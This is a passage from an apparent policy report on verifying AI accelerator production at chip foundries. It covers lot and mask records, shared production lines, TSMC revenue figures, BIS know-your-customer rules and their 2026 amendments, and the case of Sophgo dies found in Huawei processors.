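| Wafers in the declared lots | 10,000 |
| Wafers still to explain | 50 |

The repeats are normal, because when a layer prints badly, the fab can wash off the light-sensitive coating and expose the wafer again. An inspector who looked only at total mask uses would have overstated production by 180 wafers, so the log needs wafer identifiers.

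The other 50 wafers make up two lots. The inspector looks up their identifiers and finds that engineers ran one lot under a development code to test the revised mask. The other lot has a different product code and belongs to a different customer account. It could contain up to 1,600 dies, enough for 800 accelerators with two dies each. The foundry now has to explain this lot, though there may be an innocent reason, such as a purchase through a design-service company.

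The lot records show how many wafers should have finished maps. If the fab scrapped 120 of the 10,050 wafers and is still processing 300, there should be 9,630. The count for this group of wafers is the total number of good dies on those maps.

This comparison is good at finding mistakes and misplaced lots, but much weaker at detecting deliberate deception by the foundry. In the system that Haskins and Xia describe, the software that manages the lots also supplies the entries in the mask log, so someone with enough access could delete a lot's entries from both the production records and the mask log. The foundry could also make a second mask set and never register it. A set of 70 masks would occupy one machine for 35 days at 12 hours per mask, the figure that the comment on SemiAnalysis gives for the fastest machines. That is a substantial amount of machine time, but a foundry with a large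 mask shop could spare it. An inspector would need evidence from outside the fab's own software to catch either method.

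## Why do AI dies share production lines with phone and CPU chips?

Accelerators go through the same machines as phone chips and CPUs, the general-purpose processors in laptops and servers, so a foundry has to sort accelerator wafers from the rest.

A process node fixes the machines, materials and order of steps used to make a chip, and very little of this depends on what the chip is for. An accelerator and a phone chip made on the same node contain the same kinds of transistors in different arrangements, which are set by the masks. A lithography machine can print a batch of phone wafers, change masks and print a batch of accelerator wafers the same morning.

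Products on one node use the line slightly differently. For example, a chip with more wiring layers needs more passes through some of the machines. Foundries also sell several versions of each node, which share most of their equipment, and TSMC groups these versions into families. heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* reports that the 5 nm family includes the versions TSMC markets as 4 nm, and therefore NVIDIA's Blackwell and AMD's MI300 accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results as skyrocketing AI and HPC demand drives* notes that Apple uses the same version in the 3 nm family for both its A19 phone chips and its M5 computer chips.

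| TSMC family | AI accelerator | Phone chip | CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm (including 4 nm) | NVIDIA B200 | MediaTek Dimensity 8400 | AMD Ryzen 9000 |
| 3 nm | NVIDIA Rubin | Apple A19 | Apple M5 |

Cars use these nodes too. TSMC's annual report for 2025 describes N3A, a version of 3 nm for car chips.

After the last wafer step, the B200's dies go to a CoWoS line to be joined to their memory, while most phone chips get simpler packaging. Shared production lines are therefore mainly a problem for counts made at the fab.

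### Why not build a separate line for AI?

An advanced fab is too expensive to leave idle. In July 2026 TSMC announced another $100 billion investment in Arizona. C.C. Wei, its chairman and chief executive, said this would probably pay for four or more plants, some of them for packaging, according to LSEG's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Four plants would average $25 billion each. Most of the cost of a fab is machinery, which loses value whether or not it runs. If a fab has $20 billion of machines and the company writes them off over five years, depreciation is about $11 million a day.

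A mix of products helps keep the machines busy, because demand for each rises and falls at different times. In the third quarter of 2025, TSMC's phone-chip sales rose 19% on the previous quarter, mostly because of new iPhones, while sales of chips for high-performance computing barely grew. In the second quarter of 2026, phone-chip sales fell 4% and high-performance computing sales rose 20%. A fab that made only phone chips would have had spare machines then, while other customers were short of wafers.

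Phone chips also help a foundry get a new node working. Defects are common early on, and a small die is much more likely than a large one to have none. Suppose a new process has 0.5 defects per cm². A 100 mm² phone die then has half a defect on average. Under the Poisson model, about 61% of these dies have no defects, which is nearly 390 per wafer. An 800 mm² accelerator die has four defects on average, and a wafer would have about one clean die. The designer could salvage some of the others, but would have to work around several faults in each. Once the defect density falls to 0.1 per cm², a wafer has about 29 clean accelerator dies. Until then, large phone orders pay for wafers, and engineers use those wafers to find the causes of the defects.

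TSMC's 3 nm node followed this order. Apple began selling phones with 3 nm chips in 2023, and NVIDIA's first 3 nm accelerator, Rubin, came in 2026. The gap may be shorter in future. Wei said on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call that both phones and AI were driving demand for 2 nm (transcribed in 张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). TSMC says it has also optimised A14, the node after 2 nm, for both.

### What TSMC's revenue figures show

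An outsider might start with TSMC's accounts to find out how much of a shared production line is used for accelerators. The company divides its revenue by node and by "platform", the market the chips are for. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.7 billion.

| Division | Category | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer revenue by node | 2 nm | 3% | 8% |
| | 3 nm | 30% | 33% |
| | 5 nm | 33% | 28% |
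| | 7 nm | 11% | 10% |
| | Older nodes | 23% | 21% |
| Total revenue by platform | High-performance computing | 66% | 68% |
| | Smartphones | 22% | 21% |
| | Internet of things | 5% | 4% |
| | Cars | 4% | 4% |
| | Digital consumer electronics | 1% | 1% |
| | Other | 2% | 2% |

TSMC's annual report defines "high-performance computing" broadly enough to include PCs, tablets, game consoles, servers and base stations, so the category covers more than AI accelerators. By that definition, Apple's M5 belongs to high-performance computing and the A19 to smartphones, even though both are made on the same process.

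This category brought in 58% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to Manufacturing Dive. AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens" percentage, according to the text of the January 2026 earnings call on SemiWiki. Using the whole category as a stand-in for accelerators would therefore have overstated their revenue about threefold.

The ratio has probably changed since. High-performance computing's share has grown by ten percentage points, and much of that growth must come from accelerators. But accelerators can't account for all of it, because the category also includes CPUs and networking chips. Wei told investors in October that AI agents were increasing demand for CPUs, and that demand for networking chips was growing.

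Even an exact figure for accelerator revenue would not give the number of wafers used for accelerators. The platform figures cover all of TSMC's revenue, including packaging, and accelerators need expensive packaging, so their share of revenue is likely to be higher than their share of wafers. TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) gives total shipments for 2025 as 15.0 million 300 mm-equivalent wafers. It breaks down revenue, but not wafers, by node and by platform, and it has no table showing which platforms used which node.

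### What sharing does to a count

Without lot records, an analyst can estimate accelerator wafers by multiplying a line's capacity by the share of it that makes accelerators. If a line can process 100,000 wafers a month and the analyst believes 40% of them carry accelerator dies, the estimate is 40,000 wafers. If the true share is 45%, the estimate is 5,000 wafers too low. At 50 sellable dies per wafer, a realistic number for a large die with some salvage, those 5,000 missed wafers would yield 250,000 dies a month, enough for 125,000 accelerators with two dies each.

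The capacity figure may be wrong too. TSMC is converting 5 nm machines in Taiwan to make 3 nm wafers, and Wei told investors in July that it was also getting more wafers out of its existing fabs. TSMC shares capacity flexibly among its 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm nodes, so some wafers presumably pass through machines that an outsider would assign to a different node. The table shows the result if the line processes 110,000 wafers a month.

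| What the analyst gets wrong | Actual accelerator wafers | Wafers missed | Dies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share (45%, not 40%) | 45,000 | 5,000 | 250,000 |
| Capacity (110,000, not 100,000) | 44,000 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Both | 49,500 | 9,500 | 475,000 |

An error of five percentage points would be a good result for an outsider. Suppose a line had the same mix as TSMC's 2025 revenue, where high-performance computing was 58% and accelerators were about 18%. Counting all high-performance computing as accelerators would add 40,000 wafers, or two million dies, a month.

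Capacity estimates can still show whether world production is growing by 20% or doubling, but they are too imprecise to detect a diverted batch. An uncertainty of 5,000 wafers a month equals 200 lots of 25 wafers, so a foundry could make that many undeclared lots every month without contradicting the estimate.

The foundry can use lot records to count the accelerator share of a line's output instead of guessing it. The line in the example runs about 4,000 lots a month, each with a product code and a mask history. The foundry adds up the lots that carried accelerator designs, and the total doesn't depend on whether the other lots held phone chips or CPUs. One mislabeled lot puts the count off by 25 wafers, or about 1,250 dies. An error of 5,000 wafers would take 200 mislabeled lots, all in the same direction.

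Sharing production lines makes these records harder to check. To be sure that no accelerators are hidden among the phone lots, an inspector needs some access to those lots, and Apple or MediaTek may object. The inspector may not need to see much, because a phone wafer has about ten times as many dies as an H100 wafer, and the difference is obvious from the wafer map or the wafer itself. This test fails for accelerators made from small chiplets, and it can't distinguish an accelerator from another very large chip, such as a network switch chip.

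### How fast the mix can change

A fab can change its product mix as quickly as it can start different lots. If the masks exist and the customer has placed an order, the next lot can be accelerators instead of phone chips. In July, Wei described this as routine. TSMC works with its customers to allocate wafers among CPUs, GPUs (such as NVIDIA's accelerators) and "XPUs" (a loose name for other accelerators), all of which use the same advanced nodes.

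The change takes longer to reach the market. A wafer with phone circuits on it can't become anything else, so the fab has to finish or scrap the lots already on the line. If accelerators went from 40% to 50% of new wafers in January, the 100,000-wafer line would produce 10,000 more accelerator wafers a month, or another 500,000 dies, from about April or May. Some of those dies might then sit in a die bank before packaging, which Wei said was so tight that it limited his customers' growth.

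An inspector who sees only finished wafers would not notice the change until spring, but one who also sees new lots would notice it in January. An estimate of the AI share from the previous year would not reflect it.

Moving machines from one node to another is slower and hard to track from outside. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the 5 nm family's share of TSMC's wafer revenue fell from 33% to 28%, but the company's total revenue rose 16% in dollars, so its revenue from 5 nm wafers hardly changed. The drop in share therefore doesn't show whether TSMC converted machines to 3 nm, or how many.

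New fabs take years to bring into production. According to 张's transcript, TSMC expects to start volume production at a new 3 nm fab in Tainan in the first half of 2027 and at a second new fab there a year later. Its second Arizona fab should start in the third quarter of 2027, and a 3 nm fab in Japan in 2028. Forecasters of accelerator production can know about these additions in advance, but not which customers will get the wafers.

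### What a cap would mean for other customers

Suppose an agreement cut accelerator production on the same line from 40,000 wafers a month to 30,000. That would free 10,000 wafers for other products, enough for about 5.8 million phone chips a month at the yields of a mature process.

Someone would probably want the wafers. In July, Wei called the gap between supply and demand "very big". 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that in October Wei still considered the gap large and thought it was impossible to say whether it would grow or shrink. Phone makers might not take many of the wafers, because rising component prices were hurting consumer demand. CPU designers seem more likely buyers, and many of their chips would go into AI data centers.

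Over a longer period, a cap could also hurt TSMC's other customers. Wei told an analyst that TSMC's higher spending and sales were all related to AI. If a cap reduced its income from AI, TSMC might build fewer fabs, and phone and CPU designers would have fewer lines to share.

A government might prefer to limit all the wafers at a node, since total output is easier to measure than accelerator output, but this would hurt the foundry's other customers much more. If TSMC cut every product in the example by the same percentage, it would have to give up 25,000 wafers to remove 10,000 accelerator wafers. The other 15,000 would be phone chips, CPUs and other products. Rules on AI chips can affect these other customers even without a cap. For example, the Foundry Due Diligence rule presumes that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless somebody shows otherwise, so it can also apply to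 phone and car chips.

A cap on accelerators also leaves the machines in place. A line that makes only phone chips could be producing accelerators four months later if the masks were ready, so inspectors would have to keep checking the lots for as long as the cap lasted.

### The January 2026 certification

A January 2026 US policy addresses who gets shared foundry capacity. A company seeking a licence to export chips such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China must certify that the exports will not take foundry capacity from users in the United States. It must also certify that they will not delay existing or new US orders for its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times, and provide data to support both statements.

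The notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes the protected capacity in two ways. Its summary refers to "similar or more advanced products", which could mean only accelerators. Its list of conditions refers to chips made on a similar or more advanced node, which would also include phone chips and CPUs for American buyers.

This is easy to certify for chips that already exist, such as the H200s that NVIDIA had in stock at the end of 2025, because selling them uses no new wafers. New production is harder to judge. The H200 and B200 are both made on 5 nm-family processes. At 50 sellable dies per wafer, 100,000 new H200s would take 2,000 wafers, which could otherwise provide the dies for 50,000 B200s, before packaging losses. TSMC's 5 nm lines were full in the second quarter of 2026, so those wafers would almost certainly have gone to some other product. Lot records show only what the fab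 made, so they can't be used to determine whether that other product would have been for an American user.

NVIDIA can show how it divided its own wafers among its products, but it can't see how TSMC would have divided production among NVIDIA, AMD and Apple. The rule requires an independent laboratory to test the exported chips' specifications, but the notice describes no similar check on the capacity statement. TSMC's records of new lots before and after a large Chinese order would be the best evidence available, because they would at least show which customers' wafer counts fell as the H200's rose.

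## How do foundry know-your-customer checks work?

A foundry's records connect each wafer to a customer account, but the account holder may be a front for another company. Foundries therefore run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, as banks do. The foundry tries to learn who will end up with the dies and whether the dies are more powerful than the customer admits.

Foundries keep their full procedures private. The most detailed public guide is a vetting form in the Foundry Due Diligence rule. BIS (2025) requires foundries to fill in this form for one class of customer. BIS describes the form's 21 questions as best practice and warns that they are not a complete list.

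### Taking on a new customer

Suppose a chip design company with 40 employees and an office in Singapore asks TSMC for 2,000 wafers of a 300 mm² chip on a 7 nm process. The company says the chip is a processor for network equipment. TSMC has never worked with the company before.

TSMC first has to establish that the company is what it claims to be. Seven questions on the form deal with this, including whether the company lacks a website, whether its phone number has another country's code, and whether its public filings show a handful of staff when it claims to be a large enterprise. TSMC also checks the company's name, address and senior managers against the Consolidated Screening List, the US government's combined list of people and companies under trade restrictions. It checks engineers who lead technical teams too, since a blacklisted company could move its designers to a new firm that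 isn't on the list.

A "yes" to any question on the form is a cause for concern, but it doesn't end the deal. Many honest start-ups, for example, have no website. If the foundry can't explain a "yes", BIS treats it as a red flag, and the foundry must investigate before going ahead.

The foundry next checks who owns the customer. US rules depend heavily on where a company's ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of owners, has its headquarters. If a Cayman Islands holding company owns a Singapore chip designer, and a company in Shenzhen owns the holding company, the ultimate parent is Chinese. TSMC has to look up and down this chain for any company with headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Minority investors are harder to judge, because a Chinese fund with 30% of the shares isn't a parent company but may still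 have considerable influence. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, requires foreign foundries to look for any direct or indirect ownership or control from these countries.

TSMC then asks what the chip is for and whether that use fits the customer's business. It also has to consider whether the order is too large for the customer. About 197 dies of 300 mm² fit on a wafer, and at 0.1 defects per cm² about 146 of them have no defects, so 2,000 wafers would give the designer about 290,000 chips. A 40-person company with no product on sale would need to show who would buy them. TSMC should also be suspicious if a customer pays well above the market price or if payments come from a country that has no other part in the deal.

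The design is the hardest thing to check, because TSMC usually has to rely on the customer to state the chip's speed. Since 2023, BIS has told foundries to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, whatever speed the customer states. A chip with 45 billion transistors would not have triggered this warning, but BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion could also exceed the control thresholds.

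TSMC also needs to know who will package the dies, and where. If another company packages them, TSMC depends on that company to report whether the package contains HBM or additional compute dies.

The shipping route can reveal a buyer that the earlier checks missed. The form has questions about freight forwarders, which arrange transport for other companies and have no use for the chips. A forwarder listed as the final destination suggests that the chips are really going somewhere else. Other warning signs are the use of several forwarders in third countries and invoices that name companies other than the customer.

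BIS requires foundries to keep checking both the customer and the technology after production starts. Foundries must also include the vetting form in their quarterly reports on the designers that the reporting duty covers. A customer could change owners or be added to a US blacklist before its first lot is finished. A foundry could sensibly repeat the checks at each new tape-out, when a customer changes its packaging company, and when a small order suddenly grows.

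A customer who lies carefully can pass many of these checks. A website, an email domain and a local phone number cost less than one 7 nm wafer, and a friendly shareholder can hide the real owner. The questions about quantity, packaging and payment are harder to get around, because the customer needs real buyers or people willing to pose as them.

### The January 2025 presumption

Before 2025, foundries could generally accept a customer's description of a chip unless something about the order looked suspicious. BIS reversed that default with the Foundry Due Diligence rule, which it issued after dies that TSMC had made for the Chinese designer Sophgo turned up in Huawei processors. The rule took effect on January 16, 2025, and foundries had to comply from January 31.

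Under BIS's text, a foundry or OSAT that wants to export a logic chip made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with non-planar transistors at any node, must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a. It must also presume that the chip's designer made or marketed it for data centers, which affects how the rules treat gaming chips. Unless the exporter can overcome the presumption, it needs a licence wherever it would need one for a real accelerator.

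The presumption applies only to foundries and OSATs, so a company that exports finished phones doesn't have to apply it to the chips inside. It still covers most of what TSMC makes. Nodes of 7 nm and below, all well inside the limit, brought in 79% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Many of these chips have nothing to do with AI, and the rule relies on its exemptions to exclude them.

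### Three ways to overcome it

A foundry can most easily establish that a chip falls outside 3A090.a if BIS has approved or authorized the chip's designer. The foundry can then accept a data sheet that lists TPP and TPP per square millimetre values outside the 3A090.a limits.

BIS named 33 approved designers in the original rule, including NVIDIA, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, MediaTek, Boeing and the payments company Block. To apply, other designers must describe their owners and any links to governments or armed forces, list the advanced chips they expect to make, with performance figures, and agree to let US officials inspect their sites. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country are not eligible.

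Authorized designers have a lighter, temporary status. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5, which include most US allies. Neither they nor their ultimate parent can be in Macau or a D:5 country. They must also agree to give the foundry the information it must report to BIS.

The second way is for the foundry to package the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attest that the finished package has fewer transistors than a set limit. The third is for an approved OSAT to package the chip and make the same attestation. BIS approved 24 companies for this, including ASE, Amkor, Samsung and TSMC. The transistor count includes all the advanced logic dies in the package.

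| When the export is completed | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | No higher limit in the printed text |
| 2029 or later | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to last through 2028, but the text gives it only for exports completed in 2027.

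The foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors that fit on a square millimetre at that node. TSMC's 7 nm process fits about 90 million, so the Singapore designer's 300 mm² chip would count as 27 billion and pass, while a 350 mm² chip would count as 31.5 billion and fail. This method usually overestimates, because few designs are packed as tightly as the process allows. In close cases, the foundry can use standard design software to estimate the number from the layout file.

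Chips made on 16 and 14 nm processes rarely come near the transistor limit. At a typical density of 30 million transistors per square millimetre, even the largest die that a lithography machine can print in one exposure counts as having about 26 billion transistors. A company from any country that designed a single-die television chip on such a process could therefore rely on the packaging routes.

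BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limits would be an advanced AI chip, but there is at least one exception. Groq, an American designer, says its first AI chip, a 14 nm product without HBM, has nearly 27 billion transistors and performs 750 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That gives a TPP of 6,000, well above the 4,800 threshold. An approved OSAT could truthfully attest that this chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The chip would still belong in 3A090.a, and a foundry that knew its speed would have to treat it that way, but the foundry could not tell this from the transistor count alone.

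### Do the reports to BIS contain quantities?

Each quarter, a foundry must send BIS a report on every authorized designer for which it makes 3A090.a chips. The report includes the designer's name and address, a completed vetting form, the product names and the quantity sold. BIS exempts foundries from reporting on approved designers.

| Designer | How the foundry can overcome the presumption | Quarterly report under the January 2025 rule |
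|---|---|---|
| Approved, such as NVIDIA | Designer's data sheet, or a transistor count | None |
| Authorized | Designer's data sheet, or a transistor count | Vetting form, product names and quantities |
| Neither | Transistor count from the foundry or an approved OSAT | None |

The exemption leaves out nearly all the accelerators a count is meant to cover. NVIDIA, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Broadcom are all approved, so TSMC doesn't have to tell BIS how many dies it makes for any of them. The quantities BIS does receive are mainly for smaller designers' dies.

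Even these reports are hard to use for counting dies. Foundries report chips sold during the quarter, which may differ from dies made. If a foundry sells whole wafers and another company tests them, the foundry may not know how many good dies it has sold. The regulation requires quantities only for chips "classified under" 3A090.a, but BIS's explanation of the rule also mentions chips that are presumed to fall under it, so it is unclear whether a foundry must report an authorized designer's phone chips.

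### The 2026 amendments

The original rule counted every eligible designer as authorized until April 13, 2026. After that date, only eligible designers that had applied for approval would count, and they would lose their authorized status 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, 2026, to give designers more time to apply and officials more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to bring in 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. A designer that applies on the last day will lose its authorized status on June 29, 2027, unless BIS has approved it by then.

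The November 19 change was much bigger. Most of the new rule concerns Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centers, but it also closes the two packaging routes to many designers. BIS says the purpose is to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced chip production in third countries. 이형두 (2026) explained in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* that a transistor count from the foundry or an approved OSAT no longer helps if the designer is located in a listed country or has its ultimate parent there. The list covers Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, plus country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China and Russia.

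The Singapore designer's 27-billion-transistor chip would have passed on November 18 if an approved OSAT had packaged it, but it would fail on November 19. Singapore isn't in group A:1 or A:5, so the designer can't become authorized. The designer can apply to join the approved list, or the foundry can apply for an export licence. A designer with a Chinese parent can't join the approved list either, so the foundry's only option would be to apply for a licence.

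According to 이형두, small designers without approved status had been the main users of the packaging routes. The amendment aims to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and ordering AI chips from Taiwanese or Korean foundries in pieces small enough to stay under the limit. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), cites a source with direct knowledge who said that some Chinese AI chip designers could still use TSMC's 7 nm process until November 19. Reuters could not verify how they had arranged this.

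Some shipments already in transit have a 30-day grace period, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, so the details may still change.

### TSMC's guidance and the paused shipments

TSMC responded within days. Two people familiar with its guidance told Reuters that it had called a halt to affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtained a US licence. Chinese designers would generally have to use 28 nm and 40 nm processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. According to The Straits Times, TSMC had previously been able to check the computing power of certain Chinese designs and clear those that fell outside the controls. TSMC told Reuters only that it would comply with the new regulations as applicable.

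The guidance also calls for closer checks on customers' operating locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packaging companies and shipping routes. These checks extend to orders from overseas subsidiaries and intermediaries, including ones in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan, so TSMC would now ask a customer with an office in California the same questions as one in Shanghai.

Samsung also paused some shipments. 박 (2026), *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, cites a Financial Times report that Samsung and TSMC had told Chinese customers they would hold back some chips until US licences arrived. It names TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the search company Baidu's AI chip business, Kunlun, as two of Samsung's Chinese customers. The pauses did not cover everything these companies buy, and nobody has confirmed how many chips they affect.

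Phone chips were among the products affected. 박 reports that a foundry could previously avoid the licence requirement by showing that a chip was not for AI, and that the new rule restricts this exemption. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, writes that chips for televisions and cars are also at risk, because the rule covers 16 nm and 14 nm processes that are about ten years old.

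TSMC was holding orders from both Chinese and foreign designers while it reviewed them, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised in InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026). This would make sense if the foreign companies have design offices or large shareholders in a listed country. According to the same summary, a low transistor count and the absence of HBM no longer guarantee an exemption, although the United States has not banned all chips made on these processes. Faisal (2026), in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China*, also describes the deliveries as on hold during licence applications and compliance reviews. How long the pauses last will depend on how quickly BIS and the foundries work through the cases.

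### The dispute over burden and scope

BIS expected the original rule to require very little paperwork. It estimated that the rule would lead to 375 more licence applications a year, at about half an hour each, and 1,704 other submissions that would take 385 hours in total, which adds up to less than 600 hours a year for the whole industry. BIS also argued that most of the foundries' revenue came from designers in countries whose companies could easily qualify for an exemption, and that a few foundries could report more efficiently than hundreds of designers.

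These estimates don't account for licensing delays. According to 박, an industry source told the Financial Times that US officials would probably license ordinary phone chips, but that delays could seriously disrupt production. A phone maker that plans a launch around a four-month production schedule can't easily wait another two months for a licence. The November rule also closed exemptions that had kept the number of applications low. BIS has to process the extra applications, although the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026).

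American chip companies also worried more broadly about losing ground abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) complained in its comments on the January 2025 rule that other governments had been negotiating trade deals to open markets for their own companies while the United States had negotiated none. It was objecting more to trade policy than to customer checks, but the two are connected because a designer that finds American rules too slow may buy from a competitor.

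Supporters think the risk of diversion justifies the trouble. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed the November rule, saying it would close loopholes that China had exploited for years. But the statement mainly concerns remote access to American chips and does not address phone or car chips.

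Six South Korean companies are approved OSATs: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. 이형두 reports fears in South Korea that these companies and Samsung's foundry will lose business because of the change, since approved status is worth less when fewer designers can benefit from it. China has warned the United States that it will retaliate, according to The Straits Times.

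The critics are right that the rule is broad. A chip's node is easy to verify but a poor sign of whether the chip is for AI. Computing power would be a much better sign if foundries could check it. BIS could have kept the packaging routes open for single-die chips at 16 and 14 nm, which would have spared many car and television chips, but Groq's 14 nm chip shows that this exemption would not be entirely safe. Combining tests might work better, for example by requiring an old node, a small die and packaging by an approved OSAT. A 100 mm² die at 16 nm counts as only about 3 billion transistors, a tenth of the limit.

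### What the checks add to a count

The data sheet is the most useful product of these checks for counting accelerator dies worldwide, because it shows whether a design is an accelerator and how much TPP each chip adds. The customer's nationality doesn't affect the total.

A government that wants to know whose dies a foundry is making needs to know who owns the foundry's customers. Suppose three small designers in three countries each order 500 wafers. None of these orders looks remarkable by itself, but if the foundry learns from its checks that all three designers have the same parent company, it can combine the accounts and see an order for 1,500 wafers. An inspector can also use packaging and shipping details to identify other companies that should have records of the same dies.

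A mistake in these checks can also distort a count far more than one mislabeled lot. If TSMC believed the Singapore designer's story and the chip was really an accelerator, the count would miss all 2,000 wafers, or about 290,000 dies. Better lot records would not fix this, because they would still list every wafer as a network processor.

The November rule may improve some records while making others harder to get. Applicants for an export licence have to state a quantity, so BIS could soon have better figures for Chinese phone chips than for NVIDIA's accelerators. But that quantity, once licensed, is a maximum, and a company may ship less. Chinese designers that can't get licences may also move their orders to SMIC, whose customer files the United States has no comparable access to.

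None of these checks requires a foundry to total its accelerator dies, so even if TSMC carried out every check perfectly, BIS would not know how many B200 dies TSMC made last quarter. The quarterly reports already have a place for quantities, so the simplest remedy would be to extend them to the 33 companies on the original approved list. BIS has reserved the right to impose reporting on approved designers, but only in response to national security or foreign policy concerns about a particular company.

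## How did dies made for Sophgo end up in Huawei's processors?

In October 2024, TSMC learned that AI accelerators from Huawei contained dies it had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer little known outside the industry. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei for four years. Published estimates of the number of dies range from two to three million. By comparison, known cases of smuggled accelerators typically involved tens of thousands of units, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025).

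### From the 2020 cutoff to Sophgo's orders

TSMC made Huawei's original Ascend 910 accelerator. The United States imposed sanctions on Huawei in 2019 and expanded them in 2020, and TSMC says it has not supplied the company since mid-September 2020. The timing was bad for Huawei, which, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, had planned to make a 7 nm accelerator at TSMC in 2020, while Chinese government agencies were under orders to replace foreign technology within three years.

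Sophgo was not on the US blacklist. heise's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* says the company designs AI chips for specific tasks such as video analysis. The head of Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines, reportedly co-founded Sophgo. Bitmain depends on TSMC's advanced processes, so heise thought it would be surprising if Sophgo had risked that relationship to help Huawei.

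Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, put Sophgo's orders at about $500 million of 7 nm wafers. Industry sources cited by TrendForce said that a third party ordered the chips and had them shipped to China, where other companies separated the dies and packaged them into AI processors.

### The discovery in October 2024

TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to see how they were made, examined the Ascend 910B processor on a Huawei accelerator card and found that TSMC had made the die. Earlier reports had named SMIC as the manufacturer.

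TSMC discovered on October 11 that a customer's chips had reached Huawei, a Taiwanese official told AFP (Fortune, *TSMC cuts off a customer that was secretly funneling chips to Huawei*, 2024). TSMC stopped shipments to the customer and notified the US and Taiwanese governments. Taiwan's economics ministry said TSMC had not told it the customer's name, only that it was an "old client" from before the 2020 deadline. Bloomberg reported the teardown on October 22, and Reuters soon identified the customer as Sophgo.

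Sophgo said on its website that it had never done any direct or indirect business with Huawei, according to Clarke in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*. It also said it had given TSMC evidence to support this. Huawei said it had not produced any chips "via TSMC" since the 2020 rules took effect, which could be literally true if another company placed the orders.

The public evidence against Sophgo is that the die it ordered matches the die in Huawei's processor. The match is strong evidence that the dies reached Huawei, but it does not show who passed them on.

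### The US investigation and the second teardown

In April 2025 Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo and that a settlement could cost TSMC $1 billion or more. The South China Morning Post, which carried the story as *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*, said the rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. The wafers were worth an estimated $500 million, and twice that is $1 billion.

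Companies in other Huawei cases paid much less than the maximum. Seagate settled for $300 million in 2023 over more than $1.1 billion of hard drive sales, according to heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million of sales, according to *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty* (Morales, 2026). At the same ratios of penalty to sales, TSMC would pay between about $136 million and $250 million.

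As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no public announcement of a fine or settlement. Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion", but Reuters had described only a possible penalty. The investigation may still be open, since the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a statement about a different company that they don't typically comment on ongoing investigations.

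In October, Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC-made dies in multiple samples of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's next accelerator, along with older high-bandwidth memory. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC responded that this was the same die TechInsights had analysed a year earlier. If so, the 910C teardown is not evidence of new shipments, because Huawei could have been using dies it already had.

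Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that they believed Huawei was still using shell companies to have TSMC make network switch chips and a 5 nm server CPU. No published teardown comparable to those of the Ascend chips has confirmed this.

### Where does "nearly three million" come from?

The best-known estimate is from Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American research organisation RAND. He told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million chips (meaning dies) that matched Sophgo's design and probably ended up with Huawei. Patel and colleagues give 2.9 million, but the two estimates may share a source, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

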